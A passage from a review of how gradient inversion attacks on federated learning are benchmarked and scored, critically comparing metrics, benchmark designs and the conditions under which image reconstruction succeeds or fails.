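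The study is a limited test of privacy. It compares rankings of models, so it does not measure how often a score is right about a single picture. For the three object datasets, recognising a reconstruction means naming its class, which an attacker can often read from the last layer's gradient without reconstructing anything. The face results are closer to what a client would worry about, but they come from only 100 reconstructions per model.

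### The LPIPS cut-off and the clocks

Some studies also use a cut-off score to classify reconstructions. Du and colleagues treat a reconstruction as unrecognisable if its LPIPS exceeds 0.1, and much of their case that gradient inversion is a limited threat depends on this cut-off. They report no test with human judges to support it, and they describe such images sometimes as "nearly" and sometimes as "completely" unrecognisable.

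Du and colleagues' results do not fit the cut-off neatly either. In one experiment, a client trained on four CIFAR-10 images and sent its update after one or more steps. They write that the attacker can still reconstruct the data after two steps, but the optimisation attack's LPIPS there was 0.1231, which is above the cut-off and so counts as a failure. In another experiment, the client split its data into up to ten batches, and the highest LPIPS on CIFAR-10 was 0.1456. With a cut-off of 0.15, every one of those attacks would have counted as a success. The scores get worse as the client does more local work, whatever the cut-off, but the claim that the attacks fail depends on where it is set. Sun and colleagues' results for faces give little reason to trust a single LPIPS value to separate harmless pictures from harmful ones.

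PSNR cut-offs are just as unsettled. Du and colleagues regard images below 10 dB as harmless in one experiment, but in another they count an image as leaked only above 18 dB. A perfectly legible photograph whose pixels are all 0.13 too bright on a 0-to-1 scale has a PSNR of 17.7 dB, so it would not count as leaked under the 18 dB cut-off.

The same paper also contains evidence that overall similarity is the wrong thing to measure. Du and colleagues attacked ImageNet photographs by adjusting pixels, with total variation and batch-normalisation statistics as priors, and by searching a generator trained on ImageNet. The attacks recovered the outline of a clock but not the time it showed, and in pictures containing numbers or text they recovered the background but lost the writing. Du and colleagues say this happens because a gradient reflects the features that identify a category more than the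 details of one picture, and because a generator learns what a class looks like in general.

The generator attack produced much worse reconstructions of pictures unlike its training data than of familiar pictures with similar labels. It could reconstruct separate, transparent bubbles but not dense blue ones, and it did poorly on guitars drawn as art or cartoons.

These tests support the view that scores can exaggerate the danger, since a reconstructed clock that shows the wrong time may still closely resemble the original. But they include only a few example pictures, with no count of how often each detail survived, and cover only two kinds of attack. When an analytic attack isolates a single image, it recovers the exact pixels, including the hands of the clock. In *Cracking Federated Privacy* (2026), Zhu, Yang and colleagues agree that existing attacks often give coarse reconstructions,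 and they propose an attack that works from coarse to fine to recover more detail. A benchmark meant to measure whether details leak should therefore score the details, for example by having people read the clocks.

### Recognising a person or a meaning

An identification score tests whether someone could use the reconstruction to pick out the original. The evaluator mixes the original with other images and checks whether it is the reconstruction's closest match. Yin and colleagues scored GradInversion this way, counting how often the nearest match in a network's feature space was the original. The success rate should be judged against the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, so a 10% success rate indicates a considerable leak even though the attack usually fails.

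For faces, the evaluator can use a face-recognition model. *Conditional Imaging for Privacy-Preserving Visual Sensing* (2026), which concerns cameras and not FL, reports PSNR and SSIM but adds two tests, because image quality alone does not show whether identity is exposed. A detector first looks for a face in the reconstruction. If it finds one, a second network converts the face to a list of numbers, which the evaluator compares with the numbers for a reference photograph. Only reconstructions with a detectable face reach the second test, so the matching score can overstate the attack's success and should be reported with the detection rate. If the detector found a face in 10 of 100 reconstructions and all 10 matched the right person, the matching score would be perfect, although 90 people remained unidentified.

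A reconstruction can also be scored by checking whether a classifier still assigns it to the right class. Sun and colleagues tried this with two CIFAR-100 classifiers. The one with 82% accuracy on ordinary images reached a τ of 0.70 with human judgement, and the one with 65% accuracy reached 0.50. However, a classifier can accept images that no person would. Rui Wen and colleagues show images resembling random noise that a classifier assigned to the intended class with over 90% confidence. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) examined attacks that reconstruct typical members of a class from a finished model, and found that classifier scoring had false-positive rates of up to 99%.

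Newer scores use general-purpose models. *DRAG* (2025), an attack on a vision model's internal representations, measures similarity with DINO, a network trained on images without labels, as well as with LPIPS and a version of SSIM. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* uses Gemini 2.0, a model that handles both images and text, to judge reconstructions, and reports that its judgments agree well with people's.

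Rui Wen and colleagues showed GPT-4o an original face and six reconstructions, which came from models trained on between 1,000 and 20,000 images, and asked which was the most similar. They repeated each question five times. For one attack, reconstructions from the smallest training set won the majority vote for 349 of 1,000 faces, and those from the largest set for 54. FID gave the opposite order, with better scores for the larger training sets. Wen and colleagues trust GPT-4o's ranking over FID's because a model memorises more about each person when it has fewer images to learn, and because blurring around the eyes and cheeks worsens the numerical scores more than it reduces the resemblance. Their procedure only ranks the six candidates, so even the winner may be a poor likeness.

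An attacker with a good generator can produce a plausible face without any gradient. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026), which surveys attacks on the explanations that models give for their predictions, therefore recommends reporting how far a reconstruction improves on what the attacker could have guessed beforehand. It also recommends pairing every similarity score with one that measures the sensitive fact itself, such as whether a face is identifiable. For some tasks, the choice of this second score is obvious. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which attacks agents that learn to navigate, reports the four usual image scores and the share of the agent's actions that the attacker infers correctly.

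### Labels, text and tables

Labels are the easiest data to score, but there are two standards of success. A class-wise score measures whether the attacker found which classes were present, and an instance-wise score also requires the number of examples of each. For a batch of three dogs and one cat, "dogs and cats" is correct by the class-wise standard but incomplete by the instance-wise one. Recovering labels can be a privacy breach in itself, for example when they record what customers bought.

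Text scores compare the reconstruction with the original by words or by tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. Token accuracy is the share of tokens the attack recovers. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. BLEU combines matches between word sequences of several lengths. *A Unified Masked Jigsaw Puzzle Framework for Vision and Language Models* (2026) reports all of these for an attack on restaurant and shop reviews.

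The scores can differ greatly for the same reconstruction. If the original is "the cat is on the mat" and the attack returns its words in reverse, ROUGE-1 is 1, ROUGE-2 is 0 because no neighbouring pair survives, and ROUGE-L is 0.5. Reversed text would still expose a rare name or the name of a disease. Du and colleagues point to the opposite problem. If the attack returns "the cat is on the hat", it recovers five of the six words, but they count this as little leakage because the meaning has changed. That judgement depends on which word is secret. In a message about a patient's test result, getting the name right and the result wrong still reveals that the patient had a test.

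Scores based on meaning don't settle how good a reconstruction is either. Rui Wen and colleagues tested an attack that rebuilds text from embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent text. On news articles, its output had a semantic similarity of 0.66 to the originals but a BLEU score of 0.04. A reader of the reconstruction would learn roughly what the article was about but almost none of its wording. Revealing the topic hardly matters for news, but the topic of a private message may be secret.

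Reconstructed tables are hard to check by eye because a wrong number can look as plausible as a right one. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *No More Guessing* that people can often judge whether a reconstructed image or sentence is believable, but that this is far less feasible for numerical records. Evaluators usually report the average error or the share of cells the attack recovers, and both measures treat all columns alike. An attack that recovers nine of a patient's ten values but misses the diagnosis scores 90% on the second measure, while one that recovers only the diagnosis scores 10%. Scoring each column separately avoids this problem, provided the evaluator also considers the base rate. If 95% of patients do not have a disease, always guessing "no" is right 95% of the time but reveals nothing about any individual patient.

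### Averages, worst cases and cost

Papers report nearly all these scores as averages over many images, and averaging can change which attack ranks higher. Suppose attack A has an MSE of 0.0001 on one image and 0.04 on another, while attack B has 0.01 on both. B has the lower average MSE, 0.01 against 0.02. But A has the higher average PSNR, 27 dB against 20, because PSNR measures MSE on a logarithmic scale. A recovered one image almost exactly and B recovered neither, so A would be the greater threat to a client's privacy.

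In membership inference, researchers largely accept that an average can hide a few badly exposed records. Du and colleagues argue that gradient inversion is different because it usually reconstructs the images in a batch about equally well. To check this, they counted an image as leaked if its PSNR was above 18 dB and its LPIPS below 0.1, then measured the share of images in a batch that leaked and how often the most vulnerable image leaked.

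Their figures suggest that the average LPIPS hides how much leakage varies between images. For the optimisation attack on batches of 20 CIFAR-10 images, the average was 0.0932, which is below the 0.1 cut-off and so counts as recognisable. About 4% of the images leaked, less than one per batch on average, but the most vulnerable image leaked 47.5% of the time. For the generator attack on batches of 100, the average was 0.1321, which counts as safe, but the most vulnerable image leaked 8.75% of the time. The check is partly circular, since it uses the same cut-off to decide what a leak is.

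The equal-quality assumption fails when a malicious server tries to isolate one image. If such an attack recovers one of 64 images at 50 dB and the others at 10 dB, the average is 10.6 dB, which looks like a failed attack. For these attacks, a benchmark has to report the quality of the best-recovered image or the number of images above a stated quality. A worst-case score measures how exposed the client is, but the attacker may gain less because it cannot always tell which reconstruction is the good one.

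The computation an attack needs also affects the comparison. Baglin and colleagues score it because it becomes a serious obstacle for attacks that combine gradients from many rounds, since each added round increases the work at every step. The number of steps is a poor measure of computation. Du and colleagues ran their pixel attack for 8,000 steps, and their generator attack for 400 steps on the latent vector and 6,000 on the generator's weights, but a step through a generator and a step on raw pixels take different amounts of time. Running time on the same hardware is easier to compare. Baglin and colleagues also summarise recovery over a whole training run in one number, which the next section explains.

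An attacker with more computing power can also make more attempts, so the score depends on who picks the best one. If the evaluator keeps the attempt closest to the original, that choice relies on information that no real attacker has. With unlimited attempts, even random pixels would eventually produce the private image. Rui Wen and colleagues therefore require an attack to submit exactly as many reconstructions as there are originals. The attack may generate more and choose among them, but only by a rule that does not use the originals, such as keeping the attempt with the smallest gradient distance.

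## How are benchmarks for gradient inversion built?

Five studies differ considerably in what the client computes, what the attacker knows, how long each attack may run and which results they report.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2020) measured how an attack's success depends on its settings and those of the training it targets. In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues examined how far a leading attack depended on information that a real server might lack. Baglin and colleagues designed *FEDLAD* to attack a model repeatedly while it trains. In *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (2024; published in *Complex & Intelligent Systems* in 2025), Zhu, Huang and Xie ran nine attacks against clients that train for many steps before reporting to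 the server. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tuned one type of attack heavily and developed a test to find out why it fails.

| Study | What the client sends | Attacks | What varies | What the study reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | A gradient, or the change after up to 9 steps | DLG, Inverting Gradients and a new one | Starting image, stopping rule, batch size, local steps, compression | Success rate, SSIM, MSE, number of steps |
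| Huang and colleagues | A gradient | Inverting Gradients, adapted | Attacker's knowledge, batch size, defence | Average and best LPIPS, accuracy, computing time |
| Baglin and colleagues | A gradient, attacked every 500 steps | DLG, Inverting Gradients, GradInversion, Multiple Updates | Stage of training, batch size, defence | Four image scores, an index for the whole run, accuracy, time, memory |
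| Zhu and colleagues | A model after 1 to 5 epochs | Eight by the server, one by a client | Number of clients, batch size, epochs, network | The reconstructed pictures, accuracy |
| Valadi and colleagues | A gradient from one image | A strengthened form of Inverting Gradients | Network, normalisation, starting image | SSIM, LPIPS, inspection by eye, a feasibility probe |

### Success rates

Wei and colleagues wanted to measure both how well an attack works and what it costs. Their own attack resembles DLG with two changes. It reads the label from the gradient before it starts, and it begins with a patterned image, made by filling a small tile with random noise and repeating the tile across the picture. On CIFAR-10 the patterned start needed 28 steps on average, compared with 91 for ordinary noise. They then compared the attack with two others, using 100 images per dataset and ten random seeds.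 The CIFAR-10 results were:

| Attack | Success rate | Average steps | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned start | 97.3% | 28 | 0.9985 |
| DLG | 75.4% | 115 | 0.9982 |
| Inverting Gradients | 95.8% | 6,725 | 0.9984 |

The SSIM scores are almost identical because Wei and colleagues average them over successful attacks only. DLG failed on about a quarter of the images, so its average would be about 0.75 if every failure scored zero. The step counts also aren't directly comparable, because one step of L-BFGS, which the patterned attack uses, usually takes more computation than one step of Adam, which Inverting Gradients uses.

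An attack counts as successful here if the distance between the dummy gradient and the client's falls below a small threshold. A real attacker can check this without the original image. But the wrong image can also produce a matching gradient, and the results suggest this happened often. With faces in batches of 8, 76% of attacks succeeded, yet the average SSIM of those successes was only 0.456, compared with 0.998 for single faces. When the client took nine local steps instead of one, the success rate fell to 39% and the SSIM to 0.471.

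Wei and colleagues also tested clients that save bandwidth by sending only the larger entries of the gradient. On CIFAR-10, the attack always succeeded when clients dropped 40% of the entries and never when they dropped 50%. However, dropping half the gradient does not always protect the data. A year later, Huang and colleagues attacked a different network with a better-informed attacker and could still recognise CIFAR-10 images after clients had dropped 90%.

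### What the attacker knows

Huang and colleagues found two strong assumptions in Inverting Gradients, one of which concerns batch normalisation. During training, a batch-normalisation layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch, not the running averages it stores. The attack's published code gave the attacker the exact mean and variance of the private batch at every layer, which federated learning does not require clients to send.

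To see how much this mattered, they withheld the exact statistics and gave the attacker only the running averages. Normalising the guessed images with those averages worked badly. It worked better to compute fresh statistics from the guess and penalise their difference from the running averages, as GradInversion does. For a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images, this recovered the pictures with some details missing. For a single ImageNet photograph, even the best of five runs was unrecognisable.

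Without the exact statistics, the attack did only modestly worse on small images, with average LPIPS rising from 0.41 to 0.49 in a test with batches of 16. Huang and colleagues report 0.45 instead of 0.41 in another table for what should be the same result, which would halve the difference. Their claim that the attack weakens substantially therefore rests mainly on the ImageNet photograph.

The other assumption is that the attacker knows the labels. iDLG and GradInversion cannot reliably infer them from a batch of 16 images with ten classes, because at least one class must repeat. Reconstructions got worse when the attack had to search for the labels and images together, which Huang and colleagues describe as the worst case for the attacker.

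Both assumptions have become easier to meet since then. *FEDLAD* includes a method that estimates how many images of each class are in a batch:

count ≈ P − B × G / A

The attacker estimates the number of images of a class in the batch as P − B × G / A, where P is the sum of the model's probabilities for that class over the batch, B is the batch size, G is the sum of the last-layer gradient entries for the class, and A is the average over images of the summed inputs to that layer. For example, if a batch of four contains three dogs, the "dog" probabilities add up to 1.2, A is 10 and G is −4.5, the estimate is 1.2 − 4 × (−4.5) / 10 = 3. The attacker cannot see P or A, so it approximates them by running dummy images through the model.

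Valadi and colleagues showed that a server can often work out the exact batch statistics. With the usual settings, the client's new running average of each statistic is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the batch's value. The server knows the old average because it sent it. If it sent 0.50 and the client returns 0.53, the batch value was 10 × 0.53 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.80. The calculation is exact when the client takes one step, and it requires the client to share its running averages. Huang and colleagues had advised clients to use batch normalisation without sharing the statistics, which this result makes more important.

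Huang and colleagues compared defences by giving the attacker both kinds of information, so that a defence could not look good merely because the attacker lacked information. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and attacked 50 images in batches of 1, 16 and 32. Dropping 99.9% of the gradient entries hid the images but reduced accuracy from 93.4% to 83.6%. Dropping 90% of the entries worked better when combined with InstaHide, which blends several private images and flips the signs of random pixels. Accuracy was then 86.1%, and the average LPIPS for batches of 32 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for dropping 99.9% of the entries.

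They also estimated the computing time needed to recover one image. Without a defence, attacking a batch took about a quarter of an hour on one graphics card. With InstaHide, the best known attack had to recover the client's whole dataset first, and the time for one stage of that attack grows with the square of the dataset's size. They estimated 934 hours for 5,000 images and about 4.2 million hours for 500,000. These estimates are for one published method, and a faster one would take less time.

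### Attacking throughout training

Most earlier tests attacked a model at only one point, when it was either untrained or fully trained, but a server in a real system sees updates throughout training. *FEDLAD* assumes an honest-but-curious server, which may use only the information that clients normally share. Baglin and colleagues built the benchmark on Flower, a widely used federated learning library, which they extended to support FedSGD. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, for 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, attacked a batch of 8 images every 500 steps, and averaged the results over five repetitions.

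Baglin and colleagues use the same code for all four attacks. They reproduce DLG, Inverting Gradients and GradInversion by changing the distance, the penalties and the optimiser. The fourth attack, Multiple Updates by Geng and colleagues, adds up the gradient distances from several moments in training. It works only if the same batch returns each time, so Baglin and colleagues repeated the batch for every attack. A client that reshuffles its data would not give an attacker this advantage.

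To summarise a run, they introduced the Recovery Consistency Index (RCI), which is the area under the curve of LPIPS over training, divided by the length of training:

RCI = (Δ / T) × [(R₀ + R_N) / 2 + R₁ + … + R_(N−1)]

R₀ to R_N are the LPIPS scores of the successive attacks, Δ is the number of training steps between them, and T is the total number of steps. Suppose five attacks at equal intervals score 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.60. There are four intervals, so Δ / T is 1/4. The first and last scores average 0.35, the middle three add up to 1.40, and the index is 1.75 / 4, or about 0.44. Testing only the untrained model would give a score of 0.10, which would make the attack look much more successful.

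Despite its name, the index doesn't measure consistency, since an attack that scored 0.44 every time would get the same RCI. Baglin and colleagues interpret it as the quality to expect from an attack at an arbitrary point in training, which suits an eavesdropper who intercepts one update at random. It suits their own threat model less well, because a server that stores every update can attack the most vulnerable one. In the example, that server would have a reconstruction with an LPIPS of 0.10. Later failures do not make that image private again, so a benchmark should report the best score alongside the RCI.

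The main results were as follows. As with LPIPS, a lower RCI means a better attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: SSIM | LPIPS | RCI | ImageNet: SSIM | LPIPS | RCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLG | 0.205 | 0.439 | 0.441 | 0.087 | 0.525 | 0.509 |
| Inverting Gradients | 0.041 | 0.587 | 0.546 | 0.146 | 0.660 | 0.619 |
| GradInversion | 0.645 | 0.208 | 0.228 | 0.246 | 0.727 | 0.612 |
| Multiple Updates | 0.395 | 0.265 | 0.195 | – | – | – |

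On CIFAR-10, GradInversion had the best image scores, but Multiple Updates had the best RCI. GradInversion generally improved as training went on, while Multiple Updates got worse because it had to combine gradients from points further apart in training. On ImageNet, Multiple Updates needed more than the graphics card's 80 GB of memory. Among the other three, GradInversion ranked first by SSIM and last by LPIPS, while DLG ranked last by SSIM and first by LPIPS. All the ImageNet reconstructions were poor, so there is little point in ranking them.

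Inverting Gradients probably did badly because of the set-up. Each attack ran for only 50 steps, but Inverting Gradients had needed about 3,300 to 6,800 in the tests by Wei and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues gave it 10,000. The limit affects DLG less because its optimiser, L-BFGS, makes more progress per step. The choice of network may also have hurt GradInversion. LeNet as usually built has no batch-normalisation layers, so it is unclear what GradInversion's penalty on their statistics contributed. The ranking therefore shows only which attack works best against LeNet within 50 steps, not which is strongest in general.

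Baglin and colleagues tested three defences against GradInversion on CIFAR-10. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the gradients raised the RCI from 0.228 to 0.605 and lowered accuracy from 42.2% to 40.7%. Noise of 0.001 raised the RCI only to 0.311. PRECODE, which adds a layer with random outputs near the end of the network, raised the RCI to 0.638 and lowered accuracy to 38.9%. DCS, in which the client sends the gradient of a decoy image, raised the RCI only to 0.516 and lowered accuracy to 36.2%, and the run took 233 minutes instead of 89.

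The accuracy losses were measured on a weak network (Huang and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 93% on the same dataset), so they may not apply to a better model. Baglin and colleagues call the added noise differential privacy, but they don't limit the size of each gradient, so the noise provides no formal guarantee. None of the attacks adapted to the defences.

### Clients that take many steps

Zhu and colleagues tested attacks in a simulation of FedAvg. In the easiest setting, each of 100 clients held about 500 images, set aside a fifth for testing, and trained on the rest for one epoch in batches of 10, taking about 40 steps before sending its update. Only attacks that did well in this setting moved on to harder ones, which used fewer clients with more data each, batches of 50, or five epochs.

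DLG failed, as expected, because it tries to match the gradient of a single dummy batch to the combined result of 40 steps. Inverting Gradients simulated several local steps and recovered some vaguely recognisable images, but only colour blocks when each client had ten times as much data. Of the server-side attacks, only Robbing the Fed reliably recovered clear images, including from large batches and after five epochs. However, a ResNet-18 with the attack's extra layer failed to learn, while an ordinary one reached 86% accuracy, so Zhu and colleagues consider the attack unrealistic. That argument is weaker if the server sends clients the altered model for only one round and then returns to the normal one.

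Most strangely, GGL's images became clearer when clients had more data, which should have made the attack harder. Zhu and colleagues suspected that the images came mainly from the generator's training. They repeated the attack with an untrained generator and got nothing useful. This shows that the attack needs a trained generator, but not that it ignores the gradient. A better test would be to run GGL on the gradient of unrelated images and check whether the results resembled the client's data just as closely.

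Zhu and colleagues conclude that no existing attack can effectively compromise clients' images without breaking the protocol or altering the model, but one of their own experiments is an exception. They tested an attack they call DLF, which simulates a client's local training steps and estimates its label counts. It recovered high-quality images when 1,000 clients held about 50 images each and trained a simple fully connected network. They discount this case because the network reached only 51% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so few developers would choose it.

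The failures are also less conclusive than they look. The study shows pictures but no similarity scores, and it took the attack settings from the original papers, most of which attacked single gradients. Inverting Gradients did poorly even on a single gradient from one 64-by-64-pixel Tiny ImageNet picture, although Geiping and colleagues had used it on larger ImageNet photographs. The implementation or the network may explain some of the failures.

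Guo et al. and Du et al. also concluded from their experiments that gradient inversion is a limited threat in practice. But *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (Fan, Wang et al., USENIX Security 2025) reported high-fidelity reconstructions by a new attack, FedLeak, under an evaluation protocol meant to be realistic. Whether "realistic" training defeats gradient inversion can therefore depend on the protocol, the attack, or both.

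### Why did the attack fail?

A failed attack may mean that the gradient does not reveal the image, or that the search did not find it. Valadi and colleagues designed a probe to help tell these apart. The evaluator, who has the original image, draws a straight path to it from random noise:

x(α) = (1 − α) × noise + α × original

The image changes from pure noise at α = 0 to the original at α = 1. At each point, the probe tries a small step towards the original and ten random steps of the same length, and checks which lowers the gradient distance most. The score ν is the share of cases in which a random step lowers it most. A ν near 0 means the gradient consistently points the search towards the original, while a ν near 1 means the search has no useful signal to follow. The probe takes about 4,000 passes through the network, while one full attack takes about 10,000 steps, each needing more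 computation than a pass.

In tests on object detectors, which find and label the objects in a picture, ν ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 for clients in normal training mode, and every full attack failed. When the client used fixed normalisation statistics, ν dropped to 0.00 for YOLOv8-nano, and the attack recovered faint but visible structure. In the same mode, ν was 0.68 for RetinaNet. The full attack still failed, but the probe found a useful signal close to the original image, which a table of successes and failures would not show.

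The probe is more reliable at showing that an attack will probably fail than at predicting that it will succeed. ConvNeXt-T, a modern image classifier, scored 0.01 on CIFAR-10, yet attacks starting from noise did not recover its images well. The probe covers only one path through a space with thousands of dimensions, and an attack's search can leave that path and get stuck elsewhere.

Valadi and colleagues also found a purely numerical cause of failure. For YOLOv8-nano, the gradient distance changed by only about 0.0000000001 along the whole path. These differences disappear in single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, and the attack returned a uniform image. The attack worked in double precision, so a benchmark run only in single precision would have made the model look safe.

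One study judged success by eye as well as by score, and its results show that the score alone can mislead. Reconstructions from one version of ResNet-18 kept recognisable structure at an SSIM of 0.054. Reconstructions from SwinV2-T, another classifier, scored 0.338 on ImageNet but showed only traces of colour. An SSIM threshold taken from one experiment could misclassify attacks in the other.

### Shared code

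Much of this work comes with public code. Huang and colleagues released GradAttack, and Valadi and colleagues contributed to LeakPro, a library for measuring privacy leakage. Geiping, Fowl and Wen, who worked on Inverting Gradients, Robbing the Fed and Fishing, developed *Breaching* (2022). Hideaki Takahashi's AIJack simulates various attacks on machine learning. Baglin and colleagues, who built the basic structure of *FEDLAD* from parts of AIJack, argue that the earlier libraries either ran attacks on fixed, pretrained models outside any federated system or offered little evaluation.

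Researchers who propose new attacks and defences still tend to assemble their own tests. *CENSOR* (2025), a defence paper, uses five attacks on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a set of face photographs. *SVDefense* (2025) includes a platform for comparing defences and demonstrates it on CIFAR-10. *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026) compares a new attack with earlier ones on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Only CIFAR-10 appears in all three, and the networks and settings used with it can differ.

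Rewriting every attack in one codebase, as Baglin and colleagues did, removes accidental differences but may change the attacks. GradInversion, for example, had no available code in 2021, so Huang and colleagues left it out. The version in *FEDLAD* uses L-BFGS, while the one in *CENSOR* uses Adam, so two results for "GradInversion" may come from different attacks.

Papers also use the same name for different attacks. The 2026 flow-matching paper uses "DLF" for *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging*, an attack by Dimitrov and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues use it for an attack they credit to Geng and colleagues, citing the same paper that Baglin and colleagues cite for Multiple Updates. A reader who wants to combine results from these benchmarks has to compare the code as well as the labels.

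## What makes gradient inversion succeed or fail on images?

Gradient inversion is easiest with one small image, an untrained network and a single training step. Two groups, Guo and colleagues and Du and colleagues, started from that case and changed one factor at a time. Both consider the attack a limited threat in practice. Fan and colleagues, and also Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, tested newer attacks that still worked on large batches.

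Guo and colleagues drew 64 images from each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and CelebA (a set of celebrity faces). They used ResNet-18 except when comparing networks or testing fine-tuning. They tested one optimisation attack, Inverting Gradients, and at least two attacks from each of the other families. Du and colleagues tested only optimisation attacks by an honest-but-curious server. These attacks searched either over pixels or over the images a generator can make.

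### Batch size and resolution

Guo and colleagues obtained these results with Inverting Gradients on an untrained ResNet-18. Each cell gives PSNR in decibels, then LPIPS.

| Dataset | Image size | Batch of 1 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 22.0 / 0.056 | 12.6 / 0.163 | 12.5 / 0.211 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 21.4 / 0.057 | 16.7 / 0.117 | 15.0 / 0.122 |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224 | 15.8 / 0.593 | 12.3 / 0.701 | 12.2 / 0.720 |

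Reconstruction quality falls as batch size and resolution increase. Guo and colleagues found that doubling the resolution reduced quality more than doubling the batch size, as expected, since doubling an image's height and width quadruples its pixels. Du and colleagues tested batches of up to 100 images and resolutions of up to 512 × 512, also on ResNet-18, but their attacks worked well only below about 64 × 64 pixels and 30 images. The generator attack handled large data better than the pixel attack because it had fewer numbers to search for.

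Robbing the Fed, with 1,000 cutoffs, recovered at least 60 of the 64 images exactly at every batch size and on all three datasets in the table. Fishing did equally well at every batch size because it isolates one image, but it did worse at higher resolutions because it then runs an optimisation attack on that image's gradient.

GGL, which searches a generator's inputs, was unaffected by batch size, training stage or the number of local steps. This turned out to be a weakness, because when Guo and colleagues replaced the client's gradient with random noise, GGL still produced pictures of the right kind as long as it had the label. This suggests that its pictures came almost entirely from the label and the generator. Zhu, Huang and Xie's test of the same attack lacked this control.

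### A bound that does not explain the results

Guo and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why larger data are harder to recover. They bound the error of an optimisation attack after I steps:

‖x̂ − x\*‖ ≤ (1 − μ/(μ + L))^I · ‖x̂₀ − x\*‖ + κ · √(2BCHW(μ + L)) / μ

Here x\* is the true batch, x̂₀ the starting guess and x̂ the final one. B is the batch size, and C, H and W are the number of colour channels, image height and image width. μ and L are lower and upper limits on the curvature of the attack's objective, and κ limits how far the objective's slope in one round can differ from its average over several rounds. The first term shrinks with every step, but the second remains. Going from one image to 64 multiplies the second term by 8, and going from 32 × 32 to 224 × 224 pixels multiplies it by 7. Guo and colleagues conclude that the error grows with the square root of the product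 of batch size and resolution.

The bound requires the objective to be strongly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The gradient matching objective does not have this shape, because reordering a batch gives an equally good solution, and even the one-weight model had two solutions. The bound is also only an upper limit on the error, so it can rise while the actual error stays the same.

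Even if the assumption held, the formula would not predict worse pictures at larger sizes. The left-hand side adds up the error over every pixel in the batch, so it grows with the square root of the number of pixels even when each pixel is equally wrong. PSNR uses the average error per pixel. Dividing by the number of pixels cancels B, C, H and W, so with μ, L and κ fixed, the formula allows the same PSNR for 64 images as for one. The square root is also unnecessary, because it enters the proof when Guo and colleagues replace the length of a vector with the sum of the sizes of its entries, although κ already limits the length. Only the experiments therefore support the claim that size matters.

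### More pixels than parameters

Du and colleagues make a stronger theoretical claim. Suppose a model has p parameters, and therefore p gradient entries, and a batch contains B inputs of D numbers each. They state that if p is smaller than B × D, some other batch has the same gradient as the private one. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power then couldn't tell from the gradient alone which batch was real.

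For example, ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million parameters and a 224 × 224 colour photograph contains 150,528 numbers, so the theorem applies to batches of 78 or more photographs. For CIFAR-10, the threshold is about 3,800 images.

The proof starts with a small change Δ to the batch, which changes the gradient by approximately a matrix multiplied by Δ. This matrix has more columns than rows, so the product is zero for some non-zero Δ. That shows only that the gradient stays the same to a first approximation. Du and colleagues also take Δ to be a multiple of the original batch, which does not follow from the matrix's shape. The conclusion that different batches can give the same gradient is still right for typical inputs, because a smooth function that maps many numbers to fewer numbers generally gives the same output along curves of inputs.

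However, the theorem explains few of the failures in the experiments. The single ImageNet photograph that Inverting Gradients recovered at only 15.8 dB has about 1% as many unknowns as ResNet-18 has parameters, and 30 small images, the practical limit, have less than 1%. Du and colleagues accept that attacks fail long before the theoretical limit and attribute this to sparse models and limited computing power.

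The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the other batch looks noticeably different from the original. If the two differ only by faint speckle, the client has no useful protection.

A prior on natural images may also let an attacker go beyond the theorem's limit, which applies to attacks that use only the gradient. The theorem counts every possible array of numbers as a candidate, although almost none of them look like photographs. If a generator with 500 inputs could produce every photograph the clients hold, a batch of 78 photographs would have 39,000 unknowns instead of 11.7 million. An inaccurate prior, however, can lead the search to the wrong images.

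### Is the search at fault?

Fan and colleagues argue that gradient matching usually has one solution and that earlier attacks failed to find it. They ran iDLG on single images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, using a small fully connected network. The attack stalled at a gradient distance of about 0.15 to 0.2, with a PSNR of 10 to 11 dB, and restarting the search or temporarily taking larger steps did not help. When they added noise of up to 16 of 255 brightness levels to each pixel of the true images, the distance stayed below 0.1, so these noisy copies matched the true gradient better than iDLG's reconstructions did.

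This is good evidence that the search failed for single images. Their argument for a unique solution is weaker for large batches. They point out that a small ResNet10 for MNIST has 4.9 million parameters, while 64 MNIST images contain only about 50,000 pixel values. But they also attack batches of 64 colour photographs at 224 × 224 pixels. Each batch contains 9.6 million values, about twice the number of parameters in such a network, so the gradient alone can't determine the images.

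The FedLeak attack changes the search in two ways. At each step, it compares only half of the gradient entries, those largest in the gradient of the current guess. It also computes the slope of the objective at the current guess and a short distance away, then moves along a weighted average of the two slopes. Where the slopes point in opposite directions, they partly cancel, which stops the search from overshooting. The objective also includes a smoothness prior and a penalty on large activations inside the network. FedLeak does not use the clients' batch-normalisation statistics or a generator.

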